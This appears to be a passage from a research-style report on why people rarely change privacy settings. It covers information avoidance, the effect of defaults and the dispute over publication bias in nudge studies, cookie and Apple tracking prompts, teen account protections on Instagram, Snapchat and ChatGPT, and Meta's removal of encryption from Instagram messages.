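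Svirsky's experiment, unlike the previous two, shows whether people would have chosen differently if they had looked at the facts. Participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, were about to fill in a survey on their health and finances. They could stay anonymous or log in with Facebook, which would reveal their public profile and email address. One group saw plainly that logging in would earn them an extra 50 cents, and 67% refused. Another group saw the two payments but had to click a button to see which one came with privacy. The click was free and the answer appeared instantly, but 56% never clicked, and only 40% kept their profile private.

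These results count against both indifference and simple ignorance. Two-thirds of people turned down the money when they could see what it would cost them, and in the other group the facts were one click away. Suppose Alice would want $5 to share her profile. If she takes the larger payment without looking, there is a 50% chance that she gives up something worth $5 to her for 50 cents. Clicking first would save her, on average:

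0.5 × ($5.00 − $0.50) = $2.25

Svirsky explains the result as *information avoidance*, in which people prefer not to see a fact that would make them feel bad about taking the money. *Privacy and Information Avoidance* (Svirsky, 2022), the published version of the study, reports that people did not behave this way when the choice was between two money bonuses. This suggests that they were avoiding the privacy question in particular, not just being lazy.

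Svirsky goes further and argues that people who would give up nearly an hour's wages for privacy also look away. The 2018 figures don't establish that, because they compare groups made up of different people. In a third group, which faced a list of prices, 42% refused to share their profile even for $5, almost exactly the share who kept it private when they had to click. The people who cared most may all have clicked, leaving only those with milder preferences to look away.

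Svirsky happened to run an earlier round of the experiment a few weeks before the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when newspapers revealed that a political consulting firm had collected data from tens of millions of Facebook accounts. Svirsky repeated it during the scandal and again about six weeks later. When the trade was visible, the share of people choosing privacy barely changed, from about two-thirds to 64% and then 63%. When people had to click to see the trade, the share rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 46%. Each round had different participants, and other things may also have changed. But the scandal seems to have led people to check what they were giving away without making them value it more, and the effect soon faded.

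### Temptation or uncertainty?

People may put the present first because they have no idea how likely the harm is, and so treat a vague future risk as less pressing than a definite drawback today, rather than because they are giving in to temptation. Cofone tried to tell these explanations apart with an experiment on 357 people. It relied on the idea that people who expect to be tempted will pay to commit themselves in advance, like a dieter who keeps no biscuits in the house, while people who are uncertain will pay to keep their options open.

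In one experiment, participants could choose a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let the researchers publish their name and favorite drink on a website. They could also wait a week for more details before deciding. In one group, waiting cost $1, and 14.4% waited anyway. In another, deciding immediately cost $1, and 10% still paid to choose the private voucher right away. Cofone concludes that people value flexibility over commitment, and that uncertainty, rather than temptation, is the main cause of the gap between people's concern about privacy and their behavior.

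The difference, 17 people versus 12, could easily be chance. Cofone puts more weight on another result, that 60.8% of people postponed the decision when deciding immediately cost $1, compared with 21.8% when there was no penalty. But anyone who just wanted the extra dollar would also have postponed it, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

The price people accept for their data depends heavily on the kind of data, so a finding that they sell it cheaply means little unless it specifies which data. With no penalty either way, 53% of participants immediately agreed to publish their name and coffee order for an extra $2. But most of Svirsky's participants wouldn't reveal their Facebook profile for 50 cents, and many wouldn't for $5.

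### Which explanation fits best

Some people don't act because they are indifferent to privacy. In Svirsky's price-list group, 31% would share their profile for 50 cents, and they presumably wouldn't search through menus to protect it either. But indifference can't explain why two-thirds of people refuse money they can see and far fewer refuse when they have to click first.

Ignorance is the most common obstacle in the surveys, and convenience is the explanation best supported by experiments. The two probably work together. Finding out what an assistant does with chats takes a little effort and may bring unwelcome news, so people put it off and remain ignorant. If that is right, even a clear privacy policy will achieve little if nobody has to read it. Explaining what happens to chats on the same screen as the switch that controls it should work better.

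Resignation is the least tested explanation. It could be common among people who have read about repeated data breaches, and Zou's figures on human review make it somewhat plausible, but they don't show what people believe about the settings they leave unchanged.

A company such as OpenAI could separate the four explanations by randomly dividing users who have never touched the training setting into five groups:

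| Group | What appears in the chat window |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | A notice that the company trains on chats, with directions to the switch |
| C | The same notice, plus an independent auditor's finding that the switch works |
| D | The same notice, plus a button that turns training off |
| E | The notice, the auditor's finding and the button |

If ignorance is the main obstacle, many more people will turn training off in group B than in group A. If the main obstacle is resignation, many more will do so in C than in B, and if it is convenience, many more will do so in D than in B. A notice in the chat window is harder to avoid than a link. The company should check people's settings after a day instead of asking them, since people misremember what they did, and check again after three months, since some will change their minds. With about 1,800 people in each group, it would have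 an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13%. If hardly anyone turned training off even in group E, the case that people are indifferent would be much stronger than it is now.

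## Defaults: why most people keep the setting they are given

OpenAI could also skip the notices and buttons and start new accounts with training switched off, so that anyone who wanted to contribute their chats could switch it on. The starting position often matters a great deal, though it wouldn't if people had firm views about training and set the switch to match them. The *default effect* is the difference between the share of people who end up with an option when it is the default and the share who do when they have to ask for it.

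### Effort, advice and loss

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three possible reasons people keep defaults. The most obvious is *ease*, since keeping the default takes no work. *Endorsement* means people take the default as advice, because they assume whoever designed the form picked what suits them. *Endowment* means people treat the default as something they already have, and judge the alternatives by what they would give up.

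Endowment matters because people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Suppose Ben values the convenience of an assistant's memory at 5 and the privacy of doing without it at 6, and counts losses double. If memory starts on, turning it off gains him 6 and loses him 5, which feels like 10, so he leaves it on. If memory starts off, turning it on gains him 5 and loses him 6, which feels like 12, so he leaves it off. He would keep either setting even if changing it took no effort.

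Researchers can separate the three reasons by varying one thing at a time. If effort holds people back, making it easier to switch should weaken the default. If people take the default as advice, it should have less influence when they distrust whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study by Tannenbaum and colleagues that found this. They also cite Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel, who made a policy more attractive just by labeling it the status quo. The label was arbitrary and didn't change how much effort the choice took.

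In the best-known experiment on defaults, most people kept the default they were given, though changing it took only a click. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were organ donors unless they declined, and another that residents were not donors unless they signed up. A third group had to choose with no default. According to White (2021) in *The Limits of Defaults*, 82% chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default.

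The effort of one click can hardly explain a gap of 40 percentage points, so implied advice or loss aversion probably explains most of it. The default also seems to have held back willing donors more than objectors. If the active choice shows what people wanted, 79% wanted to donate, but only 42% switched when they started as non-donors, about half the number expected. Among people who started as donors, we would expect 21% to leave and 18% did, or six out of seven. Perhaps people who object to organ donation feel more strongly about it than those who favor it. But 18% of a group that size is only about ten people, so the comparison is very rough.

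The differences between real donor registers are even larger. Jachimowicz and colleagues report sign-up rates in the high nineties in opt-out countries and in the tens in opt-in countries. Everybody in the experiment at least read the question, whereas someone who has never thought about organ donation still counts as a donor in an opt-out country and a non-donor in an opt-in country. Most safety settings are more like the registers, because users who don't open the menu never face a decision.

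People also keep defaults when their own money is at stake. White cites a study by Madrian and Shea in which 86% of new employees took part in a retirement plan when the employer enrolled them automatically, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. The average effect was *d* = 0.68, where *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of individual results. This measure lets researchers combine studies that measured different things. In the 38 sets with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by an average of 27 percentage points.

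Results varied widely around that average. In 46 of the 58 comparisons the default had a clear positive effect, in ten it had no clear effect, and in two it had the opposite effect. Hardly any of this variation comes from chance differences between samples. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on other choices, and probably smaller ones on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that people hold stronger views about the environment than about products, but call this speculation.

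Two trained coders read each study and rated how strongly its design was likely to trigger three possible reasons for keeping a default: people take it as advice, see it as the status quo, or want to avoid the effort of changing it. Moving from the bottom to the top of the scale was associated with an increase in the default's effect size (*d*) of 0.64 for advice and 0.31 for the status quo. Effort ratings had no visible relationship with effect size.

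Effort may still matter. Almost all these studies made switching easy, so there was little variation for the coders to find. Real organizations can make switching much harder. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, then began requiring a notarized statement. The ratings were also guesses about what participants were thinking, and the two coders agreed only moderately about advice and effort.

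Other studies that varied effort did find an effect. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* combines five results on making an option less convenient and finds an average effect of *d* = 0.67, close to the 0.58 it finds for defaults. With only five results, the true average for inconvenience could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.19.

The time people have to decide may matter too. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, in which defaults helped more when people had to decide quickly. When they had longer, the advantage was trivial or disappeared. That seems to conflict with the retirement study, since new employees have far longer than a few minutes to fill in a form. But extra time only helps people who spend it thinking about the question, and employees can set the form aside. People decide quickly when a pop-up interrupts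 them in the middle of a task, and they usually make no decision at all about a switch buried in a menu.

### Do these figures survive publication bias?

Defaults are one kind of *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Others include reminders and simpler forms. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications on nudges and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43. Two groups of critics replied that this estimate was far too high because of *publication bias*, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes but not failures.

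Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated that the average effect of nudges fell to 0.04 after correcting for unpublished failures. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three other methods and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. DellaVigna and Linos, whose comparison is summarized in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, avoided such corrections by using complete records from two organizations that run nudge trials for governments. Those nudges raised participation by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals.

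This looks bad for nudges in general, but less so for defaults. DellaVigna and Linos excluded default changes from their comparison. Szaszi and colleagues are less pessimistic about defaults than about other nudges, but they rely on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so their view isn't independent support. Maier and colleagues did not estimate defaults separately. For all changes to the structure of a choice, a category that includes defaults, their corrected average was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and they call this evidence undecided.

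Both sides used a correction called trim and fill, which estimates what results are missing by checking whether the published ones are lopsided. It cut the average effect for all nudges from 0.43 to 0.08. For defaults, it raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80, because the results that seemed to be missing were large. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that tests for publication bias can mislead when results vary as much as theirs do, so 0.80 isn't a better estimate than 0.68. But for defaults, the correction did not show the usual pattern, in which failures go unpublished.

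The critics' corrections have also been disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates for nudges are positive, and that most are small but a few are very large. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. When fitted to these results, they put the center of the curve near zero and treat the published results as its right-hand half, which implies that many harmful nudges went unpublished. Another possibility is that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. We can't tell from the published results which is true.

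Data Colada, a blog on research methods, rejects the averages, corrected or not, because they combine studies that have too little in common. That is a reasonable objection to averaging studies of reminders with studies of dinner portions, but researchers still need a way to tell which nudges work. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a review of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, that found no reliable way to do so.

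Defaults still have a better record than other nudges, and a statistical quirk is unlikely to explain their large effects on retirement saving. A company that changes a default should expect a difference, but it shouldn't count on 27 points, so it would have to test the change on its own users.

### Cookie notices

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the cookie notices that more than 80,000 visitors saw on a German website. Highlighting or preselecting the option to accept strongly affected what people chose. They concluded that if websites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose separately, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to cookies from other companies.

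Many people ignore a cookie notice or close it without reading it. With unticked boxes, they all count as refusing, so a 99.9% refusal rate doesn't mean that 99.9% of visitors object to cookies. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin found acceptance above 50% with banners that weren't manipulative. The two studies used different websites and people, but a gap this large suggests that many visitors have no strong preference and take the easiest option.

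In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of effort more directly by showing 40 people eight common designs of consent notices as they browsed. Removing the button for refusing all cookies from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse on a later page. Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the notice was a banner or blocked the whole page.

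Moving the refusal button one page away keeps the options the same and changes only the effort needed to reach them. The sample of forty people is small, but each person saw many notices, and the result is consistent with the larger cookie studies. So effort seems to affect privacy choices, even though the coders found no sign of such an effect in studies of defaults in general.

A company can also require users to choose. Since iOS 14, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Social Media Today reports that many users refused, whereas few people change privacy settings they have to find themselves. The wording of the two options probably contributed to the refusals, along with the forced choice.

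### Encryption that nobody had to choose

Encrypted web connections, marked by "https" in the address, spread without most people noticing. The browser and the website agree on a secret key and use it to scramble everything they send each other, so a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi can't read it. The website can still read everything, so this is weaker than end-to-end encryption between two people.

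In the early 2010s, many websites didn't offer encrypted connections, or offered them only on request. Careful users could install HTTPS Everywhere, a browser add-on that requested the encrypted version of a page, but it couldn't protect them on sites that didn't have one.

Website owners had to make the switch to encryption. Each needed a *certificate*, a file that proves a site's identity to the browser. Certificates used to cost money and take some work to install. In 2015 a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser started labeling every unencrypted page "Not secure", which gave owners another reason to switch. Let's Encrypt reported in February 2020 that 81% of pages loaded worldwide used encryption, up from 58% in June 2017.

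The rise in web encryption is not a default effect of the kind the experiments measure, because most visitors never had a choice to make. Nobody needed to see encryption as a recommendation or fear losing it. It also barely inconvenienced them, since encrypted pages look and work the same as unencrypted ones. When a default gets in people's way, they have a reason to turn it off, and its success then depends on how hard that is.

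### Instagram's 97%

Instagram's Teen Accounts limit who can contact a teenager and what the teenager sees, and Meta, Instagram's owner, puts all teenagers in them automatically. Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* reports that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 in the United States have kept these restrictions. But users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any of them, so the figure measures a default that these users can't loosen on their own. It includes teenagers who hate the restrictions but have strict parents or never dared to ask.

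Parents can agree to loosen Meta's settings for users under 16 and evidently seldom do, but many may never have been asked. Meta could learn more from users aged 16 and 17, who can change most of the settings themselves. If nearly all of them also kept the restrictions, the default would be holding even without the need for a parent's permission. If half of them dropped the restrictions soon after turning 16, the permission requirement was probably the main reason they had kept them until then.

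The 97% also leaves out teenagers who signed up as adults. Meta uses AI to look for them, but it can't catch everyone. If, hypothetically, one in five users aged 13 to 15 had an account that Meta treats as an adult's, the share with the protections would be 0.8 × 0.97, or about 78%.

### Parental supervision, which families must set up

Instagram's parental supervision, which lets parents see whom their teenager messages and limit time on the app, is opt-in. *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them*, a Washington Post article quoted by Social Media Today, reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on supervision by the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of those teenagers' parents had adjusted any settings. The article drew on people familiar with the company's figures. Fewer than 1% of teenagers on Instagram therefore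 had a parent who had changed a setting.

Supervision has grown since then. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More*, published in May 2026, reports that the number of supervised US teenagers more than doubled in a year. Meta doesn't give the number, so the share of teenagers supervised could have risen from 2% to over 4%, or from 10% to over 20%.

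Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told a Senate committee in January 2024 that the company's messaging app, Snapchat, had about 20 million teenage users in the United States. About 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's through the app's Family Center, and about 200,000 parents were using it.

ChatGPT restricts content automatically, but it alerts parents to a possible crisis only if the family has linked accounts. As of August 2026, outsiders didn't know how many accounts were linked, according to *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, which Torney and Radesky wrote for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families.

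| Protection | What a family has to do | Share of teenagers who have it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's automatic restrictions | Nothing | 97% of US users aged 13 to 15 |
| Instagram's parental supervision | Set it up | Under 10% at the end of 2022 |
| Snapchat's Family Center | Link accounts | About 2% in the US in January 2024 |
| ChatGPT's automatic protections | Nothing, if OpenAI identifies the user as a teenager | Unknown |
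| ChatGPT's alerts to parents | Link accounts | Unknown |

The difference between 97% and 10% doesn't measure the effect of defaults alone, because content restrictions and parental supervision are different things, and families may want one without the other. Supervision also requires work from the parent and cooperation from the teenager, and it isn't locked on. To measure the default effect, Meta would have to start some families with supervision on and others with it off, which it can't easily do without knowing who each teenager's parents are.

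If families link ChatGPT accounts as rarely as Snapchat accounts, about 98 out of 100 teenagers have no parent who could receive an alert. OpenAI could not fix this just by changing a default, because there would still be no linked parent to alert. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) points out that OpenAI's protective defaults also don't cover training on teenagers' chats.

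### When parents link accounts and no alert comes

The Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, also tested whether the protections work for teenagers who have them. Parents with linked accounts can't read their teenager's chats, as TechRepublic notes, so they depend on the alerts. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played teenagers in crisis. One character was a 14-year-old asking for a plan to end her life, and another was a 13-year-old asking how to cut herself more deeply. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert.

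Alerts arrived on two older accounts that the testers had used for weeks. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, one account produced two alerts in 990 prompts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, the second account produced two alerts in 450 prompts, both within an hour. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of those 450 prompts called for a crisis resource such as a hotline. Comparing two alerts with 251 prompts exaggerates the failure, because one alert can be enough to warn a parent about a whole conversation.

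OpenAI disputes the results. It told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. A representative said in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) that OpenAI first checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked.

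The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its findings. OpenAI's explanation could account for the missing alerts in the first group but not the second, unless linking sometimes takes much longer. The institute doesn't say how many accounts were in each group, so it's unclear how much of the result that explanation could account for.

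Its own explanation is that alerts depend on weeks of worrying conversations, so a teenager's first disclosure may not trigger one. That is possible, but the account that produced alerts after the launch was also paid and had been linked for much longer than the new accounts, which were free. A better test would link two sets of free accounts for a week, use one set only for homework and the other for conversations about a crisis, and then send the same explicit message from both.

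Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Despite this possible motive for leniency, it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Whoever is right about the cause, parents who had linked accounts a few minutes earlier would reasonably have thought the alerts were working. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after the test.

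The automatic protections did better in some respects. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally didn't give out methods of self-harm. On 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of answers urging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% before the launch to 94% after it, but the share naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused either change. The company also told Fried that hotline information appears more often for users under 18 in its own, larger dataset.

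Parents could also mistake a default for a lock. They can set Study Hours, when new ChatGPT chats start in a mode that guides a student through homework instead of giving the answers. The mode works by putting "@study" in front of each message, which a teenager can delete. When testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI says it meant Study Hours to be flexible. Quiet Hours, when a parent blocks ChatGPT entirely, are closer to a lock, but testers got around them by changing the device's time zone.

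All of this assumes OpenAI knows the user is a teenager. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then talked about middle school, locker combinations and being 13. After about 1,000 prompts over seven days, none of the accounts had moved to the teenage version, even though ChatGPT sometimes correctly mentioned the user's age in its answers. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction weighs several signals and can take up to two weeks, so the test may have ended too soon. In the meantime, OpenAI gives such users some extra protection, but less than if they had entered their real age.

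## What low uptake does and does not show about demand

Companies also use adoption figures as evidence of what people want. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages. A spokesperson, quoted in Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs*, explained that "very few people were opting in". Spelled out in full, the argument goes:

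1. Few people switched the feature on.
2. People switch on the features they value.
3. So few people value this one.
4. A company can reasonably remove a feature that few people value.
5. So Meta can reasonably remove encryption from Instagram.

Meta stated only the first step and the decision, but it needs something like the others to get from one to the other.

### How Instagram's encryption came and went

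In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called encrypting all private communications "the right thing to do". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes a 2022 white paper in which Meta promised default encryption on both Messenger and Instagram. Meta began making encryption the default on Messenger in 2023, but only ever offered it as an option on Instagram.

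Many Instagram users could not have turned on encryption for their chats. Engadget reports that Meta offered the option only in "some areas" and that people had to enable it for each chat. In Spain, Wicho (2026), in *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado*, published a screenshot of an account whose settings did not include it. Where the option existed, EFF counted four steps to enable it and says few people knew about it. Meta ended the option on May 8, 2026, and referred anyone who still wanted encryption to WhatsApp.

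### How few is "very few"?

Meta declined to say how many people had used the feature, according to EDRi's *Instagram Scraps Message Encryption in May 2026* (2026). An uptake figure also depends on what it is a share of, so a company could truthfully report different figures for the same feature. Suppose an app has a billion users, of whom 200 million have the option and 4 million use it. Uptake is 0.4% of all users but 2% of those who could have turned it on. If those 4 million people each encrypt one chat in 20, about 0.02% of all chats are encrypted.

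Still, Meta's critics don't dispute that use was low. They dispute what follows from it.

### Do people switch on what they value?

Since people drop out at each step between having a control and using it, low uptake can hide much higher demand. If demand is the same everywhere and only people who want encryption turn it on, then:

demand = uptake ÷ (share who have the option × share of those who know about it × share of interested people who go through the steps)

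In the invented example, 0.4% of all users turn on encryption, and 20% have the option. If half of the users with the option know about it, and half of those who know about it and want it turn it on, then 8% of all users want encryption. If only 20% of the users with the option know about it, and a quarter of those who know about it and want it turn it on, then 40% of all users want it. Demand is as low as 0.4% only if everyone has the option, everyone knows about it and everyone who wants it turns it on.

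Sifaoui (2026) makes the same point in *Built to fail*, calling low adoption under these conditions "an expected outcome of design choices". The Global Encryption Coalition (2026), whose steering committee includes Mozilla and the Internet Society, asked Meta to reverse the decision and make encryption the default on Instagram.

But this reply doesn't show that many people wanted encryption. If 99% of Instagram users were indifferent to it, a hidden option would also have had very few users. Some people who cared may have moved their sensitive conversations to WhatsApp. That would help Meta's case for removal, since those people would lose little. However, WhatsApp is only a substitute if the other person uses it too.

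### The child-safety case

A better argument for removing encryption is that a company can't scan messages it can't read, so it finds and reports less child abuse. This argument doesn't depend on how many people used encryption. Meta's staff estimated the effect for Messenger in a February 2019 briefing document, which became public through a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. According to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld, they calculated that encryption would have cut the company's reports of child nudity and sexual exploitation in the previous year by 65%, from 18.4 million to 6.4 million. According to a later version of the document, Meta would also have been unable to volunteer data to law enforcement in 600 child exploitation cases and 1,454 sextortion cases. In 2023, staff were still warning that 7.5 million reports a year could disappear, according to IBTimes UK's *Unsealed Court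 Documents Reveal Meta Staff Flagged 7.5 Million Annual Child Abuse*.

Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, argued in 2019 that encryption would do far more harm on Messenger than on WhatsApp. Facebook helps adults find children they don't know and then move to a private chat, while WhatsApp does little to connect strangers. The same reasoning applies to Instagram. TikTok told Gioino (2026, *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*) that it deliberately omits end-to-end encryption to deter people who would share illegal material. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, was "really pleased" by Meta's decision to end such encryption on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Ends End-To-End DM Encryption*.

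The 65% estimate predates the safety features Meta built for encrypted chats, such as one that stops adults from starting conversations with minors they don't know. People can also still report messages they receive in encrypted chats. Several reports can concern the same image, so a fall in reports doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in the number of children protected. Even so, the new features would have to work very well to make up for a loss that large.

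The estimate also assumes that encryption is on for everyone. If only 0.4% of Instagram users had turned it on, removing it would bring back few reports, unless abusers were much more likely than other people to use it. They may have been, since people hiding a crime have a good reason to go through four steps. But the estimate is a much stronger argument against encrypting every Instagram chat by default, which the critics want, than against the little-used option that Meta removed.

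### What is known about Meta's motives

Sifaoui and other critics suspect that Meta had reasons besides low use. The table separates the facts they cite from what they or others infer.

| On the record | Conjecture |
|---|---|
| Meta gave low use as its reason | Low use was an excuse |
| Senior staff warned in 2019 that encryption would hide abuse | Those warnings led to the removal in 2026 |
| Duties under the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images shared without consent, began on May 19, 11 days after the removal | Meta chose the date because of the law |
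| Meta disclosed in December 2025 that people's conversations with its AI tools may inform advertising | Meta wants to use private messages between people for advertising |

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, insists that the timing was deliberate. Sifaoui is just as critical of Meta but says nobody has established whether it was. The law requires platforms to take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request, which they can do without scanning everyone's messages. Meta also kept encryption on Messenger and WhatsApp, which makes it less likely that the law forced Meta's decision. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British civil liberties group, worries that Meta "may be caving to government pressure", but that is also a guess.

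### Asking everyone: Apple's tracking prompt

An active choice gives better evidence of demand, because even people who have never heard of a feature have to answer. Apple ran something close to this test on iPhone users. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognize the same phone in different apps. Users could once withhold it through the Limit Ad Tracking setting, which was off by default. *ATTention Please!* (Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that most users didn't know the setting existed.

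In April 2021, a policy called App Tracking Transparency introduced the prompt about tracking across other companies' apps. The user must tap either "Ask App Not to Track" or "Allow" to continue.

In *Redefining ATT opt-in measurement*, Rosenfelder estimates that 10–12% of users had blocked tracking for the whole phone through the settings. Among people who see the prompt, 60% refuse. Applying Meta's reasoning to the old setting would have led to the conclusion that about one iPhone user in nine objected to tracking. The comparison is imperfect because the old setting covered every app and the prompt covers only one. Rosenfelder's employer, AppsFlyer, also sells advertising measurement, and its estimate is rough. But the gap is nearly 50 points, so it would still be large even if the estimate were well off.

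The share of people who allow tracking has risen over time. Adjust, a competitor of AppsFlyer, measured it at 16% in May 2021 and 25% in 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. Adjust's *Mobile app trends* (2026) puts it at 35% in early 2025 and 38% a year later. Even when everyone has to choose, the share also varies widely by type of app and by country. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates*, which covers the second quarter of 2025, reports 14% for education apps, 50% for sports games and 50% for Brazil.

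The opt-in rate also depends on how companies count and when the app asks. Rosenfelder reports that 40% of people who see the prompt allow tracking, or 30% if the total includes children and others who never see it. Among people who saw the prompt as soon as they opened the app, 36% agreed, compared with 45% of those who had already been using it. Rosenfelder attributes the difference to growing trust, but people who disliked the app may have left before it asked them.

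### How wording can bias the answer

For its own advertising, Apple uses a different prompt from the tracking prompt. It asks about "personalized ads", describes their benefits and puts the option to accept first. In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads* (2024), Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues randomly showed one of the two designs to 11,000 iPhone users in the US and UK, as if it came from Apple or a well-known company such as Nike. Of those shown the tracking prompt, 13% said they would accept, compared with 25% of those shown the personalized ads prompt.

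The difference was even larger among people who said they liked personalized ads. Baviskar and colleagues report it as 15.1 percentage points, but their regression coefficients imply about 30, with 62% accepting Apple's own prompt and 32% accepting the tracking prompt. The tracking prompt also misled people. About 75% of those who saw it thought that agreeing would share their location with the app, compared with 66% for the other prompt.

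Two of the five researchers work for Meta, which loses advertising revenue when people refuse tracking. The participants also only said what they would do, and the 13% who agreed is far below the share who agree on real phones. Neither problem explains the gap between two randomly assigned groups. It is harder to say which prompt is biased. Someone can like personalized ads and still object to the tracking behind them, so refusing isn't necessarily a mistake. A prompt that mentions only the ads or only the tracking leaves out either the loss of privacy or what the user gets in return.

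The sentence that app developers can add to Apple's prompt seems to matter less. In *Ask App Not to Track* (DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell, 2021), 950 people installed a news app that showed one of nine versions of the request. About 42% allowed tracking whether the sentence stressed the benefits of agreeing or the drawbacks of refusing. The purpose of the tracking made more difference. When it was to personalize articles, 50% agreed, compared with 36% when it was to share data for ads elsewhere. With only about 100 people per version, though, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

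Developers often break Apple's rules for the sentence explaining why an app wants to track the user. Mohamed and colleagues examined the requests in 4,000 apps and found that 59% misled users, offered them incentives, used confusing terms or didn't make the purpose clear. They also surveyed 114 iPhone users and found that people thought refusing would protect all their sensitive data, including their email address and location, when the phone strictly blocks only the advertising identifier.

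Germany's competition regulator, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), took the preliminary view that Apple's prompts steer people toward refusing other companies' requests and accepting Apple's. In August 2026 Apple agreed to redesign the prompts in Germany, according to PPC Land (2026). It will remove the word "tracking" and a warning hand symbol, and make the wording and order of the options more alike. Apple rejects the regulator's assessment, and the case ended without a fine or a finding that Apple broke the law. The regulator's president, Andreas Mundt, said the aim was to let people make a free and informed decision, not to increase consent.

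Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make the changes. Researchers could then compare German acceptance rates with those in neighboring countries, before and after the changes. But it would be hard to isolate the effect of the word "tracking", because developers will also get up to 4,000 characters to make their case.

### The same feature, offered three ways

A company can run an experiment to learn what its users prefer. Suppose a messaging company builds a setting that encrypts everything a user sends, and all its users can already receive encrypted messages. The company randomly assigns 30,000 users to three equal groups and checks their settings after three months. These figures are invented.

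| How the app offers encryption | Share who have it on | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 3% | About 3% want it enough to find it and turn it on |
| Opt-out | 96% | About 4% dislike it enough to find the setting and turn it off |
| Active choice | 55% | 55% pick it when asked in these words |

Because users were assigned to the groups at random, preferences should be much the same in each group. Roughly 3% of users would seek encryption out, 4% would turn it off, and the other 93% would keep whatever they were given. The active choice shows which way that 93% leans. If everyone who would seek encryption out also picks it when asked, and everyone who would turn it off refuses it, then the 93% consists of 52% of users who lean toward encryption and 41% who lean against it.

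The company could conclude that 97% of people don't want encryption if it looked only at the opt-in group, or that 96% do if it looked only at the opt-out group. Both conclusions would be wrong because they ignore the effect of the default. The organ donation experiment also compared opt-in, opt-out and active-choice groups, and the active-choice result was close to the opt-out result.

Low uptake sometimes does reflect low demand. If only 5% of the active-choice group had picked encryption, the 3% in the opt-in group would have been a good guide to demand. The company can't know whether this is the case until it asks users to choose.

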